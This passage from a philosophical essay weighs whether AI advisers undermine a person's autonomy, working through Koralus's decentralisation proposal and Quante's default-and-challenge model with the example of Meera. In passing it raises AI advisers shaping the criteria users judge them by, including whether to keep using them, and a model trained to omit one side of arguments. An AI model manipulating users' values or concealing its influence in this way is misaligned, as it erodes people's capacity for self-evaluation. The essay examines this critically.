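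Koralus hopes to prevent this through decentralisation. Users would control their own systems, choose among competing ones, and draw on questions that matter to communities they choose. This would help if the systems really differed. But he also warns that AI advisers could shape the criteria people use to make choices, including whether to keep using those advisers. Competition will not correct a tutor's influence if its users compare it with other tutors by criteria they learned from it. A good helper should therefore also encourage questions about itself, such as who chose its questions and what it tends to leave out. Otherwise Meera would reflect on her history without considering the helper's influence on her, which is the part that matters most for Christman's test.

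### Presuming autonomy until someone objects

Under Quante's default-and-challenge model, we presume that Meera is autonomous until someone gives sufficient reason to doubt it, so she does not first have to pass a test. He thinks we can recognise particular things that undermine autonomy, and do not have to answer every imaginable doubt before we respect people's decisions. He also thinks that treating one another as autonomous ultimately rests on trust.

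The claim that AI has influenced everyone is true of all users and all their opinions, so it gives no special reason to doubt what Meera thinks about her parents and is not a challenge of this kind. This is an advantage of Quante's model, because the problem of shaped reflection then cannot remove a whole population's autonomy all at once.

Challenges to a person's autonomy usually depend on a contrast. A doctor questions a refusal of treatment because the patient has a fever and said something different yesterday. A family worries about a daughter in a cult because she no longer resembles her old friends. If AI has influenced everyone in the same way, nobody stands out, and the contrast has to come from the past or from another population.

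Researchers could use surveys that began before chatbots to check whether the values that models favour became more popular after a release or an update while comparable values did not. This would adapt the method Yakura and colleagues used for words. Researchers could also compare regions or schools that use different models. If most people could no longer give a fair account of a view their parents held, that would suggest a loss of the capacity to reflect.

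To show that AI had undermined a population's autonomy, a critic would need evidence that it changed people's values in a way they could not examine or would have rejected. Company records might show, for instance, that developers had trained a model to leave out one side of an argument. A change in values would not be enough by itself, because AI might have given people good reasons for it, just as attitudes to smoking changed across whole countries because people learned that it causes cancer.

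Even then, the challenge might not apply to Meera. We cannot tell from a shift in a national average whose values changed, and if we withdrew the presumption from everyone, most adults would lose their basic autonomy. Quante objects that Christman treats alienation only as a fact about an individual's psychology, when it can also describe social conditions that make it hard for people to develop or use their capacity to evaluate themselves. His objection suggests a better response, which is to direct the challenge at those conditions. A regulator might make the company restore the arguments its model had left out, and schools might stop relying on a single model, while Meera went on deciding for herself how far from her parents to live.
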